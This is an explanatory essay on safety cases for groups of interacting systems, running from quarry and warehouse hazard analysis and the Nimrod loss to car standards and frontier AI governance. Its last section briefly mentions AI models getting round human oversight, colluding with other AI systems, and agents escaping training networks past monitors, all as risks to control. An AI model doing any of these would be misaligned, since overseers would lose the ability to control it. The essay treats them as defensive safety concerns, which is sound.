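A safety case normally covers one system and has one owner. The University of York's guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE) mostly follows this pattern. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage process that an engineer repeats as the design develops. The engineer derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. In the first stages, the engineer defines the operating context and looks for hazardous scenarios in it. A later stage covers what happens if the system leaves that context.

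The safety case therefore treats neighbouring machines as part of the surroundings. This works well if they behave in known ways, and *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* notes that SACE is for complex but known domains. It works less well for the groups that *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) describes. In the paper's example, several city councils each own drones that come together to monitor a flood. Engineers know only some of the drones in advance, and each council can change, add or withdraw its own.

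Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, offer a process called SafeSoS that starts with the group. It works at three levels:

1. At the *macro* level, the analyst sets the boundary of the whole group, describes its surroundings and typical uses, and asks the people involved which losses matter most.
2. At the *meso* level, she describes how the member systems connect and interact.
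3. At the *micro* level, she describes each member and what it contributes, with help from the engineers who built it.

She then examines the result with HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry that applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "incorrect" to each activity or message.

Javed and colleagues illustrate SafeSoS with a quarry where driverless vehicles carry stone between two crushers while people operate an excavator and a wheel loader. A fleet control system directs the vehicles over a wireless network. A worker can also drive one vehicle at a time with a handheld remote control, for example to take it away for repair. The guide words apply naturally to the handover between fleet control and the worker. For "late", the analyst might ask what happens if fleet control receives word of the takeover only after ten seconds and has meanwhile sent another vehicle along the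 same track. For "more", she asks what changes when the number of vehicles changes.

Another way to look for hazards between systems is to go through their types. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, uses a classification that Redmond published in 2007. The warehouse has examples of every type:

| Type of hazard | Cause | Warehouse example |
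|---|---|---|
| Reconfiguration | The group changes from one state to another | A third robot starts work before the scheduler has a record of it |
| Interface | Something passes over a planned connection | A late copy of "aisle clear" reaches the scheduler |
| Proximity | Something passes between systems in another way | Robot A drops a box in robot B's path |
| Resource | A shared resource runs short | The radio carries too many messages |
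| Interoperability | The receiver misreads the sender's meaning | B reports "clear" when only its front wheels have left the aisle |

Axelsson recommends treating each member of a group as a black box as far as possible. He warns that engineers, who often have plenty of documents about the individual machines, can spend so long on these that they overlook the risks between machines. He also describes practical problems with applying STAMP to groups of vehicles. Owners were often reluctant to share details for commercial reasons, so the analyst had to guess. STAMP also assumes a fixed control diagram, but these groups keep forming and dissolving.

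Several owners could instead connect their safety cases. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) refers to a proposal for interlocking safety cases for unmanned aircraft that share airspace. In the warehouse, robot A's case might assume that B gives way within a second, and B's owner would have to justify that claim in its own case. This resembles a contract, with the advantage that B's owner can support the claim with test results or operating records as well as proof. But somebody has to notice when an update to B invalidates the evidence that A's case relies on.

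### Do safety cases find dangerous interactions?

There is little direct evidence on whether writing a safety case helps teams find harmful interactions. A good experiment would give several teams the same design, ask some of them to write a safety case, and compare the interactions each team identified with those that later caused trouble. No published experiment seems to have done this. Javed and colleagues explain how SafeSoS works at the quarry, but they don't report how many hazards it found or compare it with another method.

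The survey *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms of assurance cases from earlier research, including a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument, difficulty in expressing uncertainty, and confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to argue that the warehouse is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

The worst known failure of a safety case involved an interaction between two systems. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped into a compartment and touched a very hot air duct. The fuel system and the duct had separate purposes and no planned connection, so this was a proximity hazard in Redmond's sense. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence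 project team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have caught the danger. He found that many people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

The Nimrod safety case shows that a regulator can't treat the existence of a safety case as evidence that somebody has found the interactions. The regulator could instead ask an independent team to look for hazards first and then check whether the safety case includes them. One bad safety case, for an old aircraft with a crew, doesn't discredit the method. Haddon-Cave blamed how people had done the work and wanted safety cases improved rather than abolished.

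### What the standards require

Three industry standards shape the safety cases of driverless cars. They differ in which interactions they cover.

| Standard | Main subject | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Electrical and electronic systems that malfunction | Between systems inside the vehicle |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functions that are inadequate even when nothing breaks | Between the vehicle, its users and the traffic and conditions around it |
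| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for an autonomous product | Also with pedestrians, other road users, infrastructure and remote support |

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 makes a safety case mandatory. ISO 26262 would apply if a car's brakes failed because of a fault in another of its computers, while ISO 21448 would apply if the brakes worked but the camera mistook a white truck for the sky. ISO 21448 directs engineers to reduce known and unknown dangerous scenarios, although nobody can directly measure how many unknown ones remain. UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must address but doesn't set a pass mark. All three standards are written mainly for the maker of one product, so none makes anyone responsible for analysing four makers' cars at one junction.

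The law is moving in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Countries that have signed the relevant agreement must now decide how much of the regulation to put into national law. A companion regulation, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave its members six months to object, and the companion regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

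The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving apply to systems that drive without constant human attention in at least some conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than pass fixed tests. They also need a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management systems and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users.

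Comparing a system with a careful driver makes sense for one car but can miss problems caused by a fleet. A careful driver might wait a minute at a dark junction, and nobody would call that dangerous, but when hundreds of Waymo cars waited in San Francisco, they blocked emergency vehicles. The summary of the draft global regulation in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, mentions interactions between the system and its user but not between driverless vehicles. The summary is short, so the regulation itself may cover interactions between vehicles, and the required monitoring could reveal fleet problems after they happen.

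NHTSA's own plans relate more closely to San Francisco's experience. In July 2026 it asked for comments on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on emergency responders, remote assistance, work zones and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments are open until July 2027, so final guidance is some way off.

A group of systems may also need someone responsible for the whole. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework with three layers: governance, which includes regulation; management of individual systems; and technical work and daily tasks. People can act at each layer during design or while the system is running. The Überlingen collision, one of the case studies, involved problems at every layer. The international rules on TCAS were partly contradictory, managers tolerated a controller working alone, and TCAS had no link to the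 ground.

The framework helps identify who could have prevented an accident, but it doesn't predict accidents. In an early trial, 131 participants in two online workshops in 2020 found it broadly helpful. McDermid and colleagues observe that some industries have steadily cut accidents for years through good management and governance, but warn that growing complexity is now outpacing those methods.

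### Rules for frontier AI

Rules for the most capable AI models have some of the same provisions, but focus on the model rather than the whole system. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with its AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit both. The framework's risk assessments cover OpenAI's released models and some internal uses, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight.

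The European code mentions interactions more directly than the car rules seem to. It lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. But a developer can assess only how its model behaves with the other systems it has access to. The code also has no equivalent of the careful driver, a familiar standard of behaviour that a regulator could use to judge the result.

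Safety cases came to this field more recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It left out the companies that build products on top of these models, even though these companies often connect agents to one another and to real payments or machines. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate as in its early stages.

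In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs. The finished model can't be tested that early, but the case could treat the training run itself as a system. The developer would have to argue that agents in training can't reach outside networks, that the monitoring still works when thousands of them run at once, and that somebody has the authority to stop the run. Engineers could test much of this in advance by running older models in the same environment.
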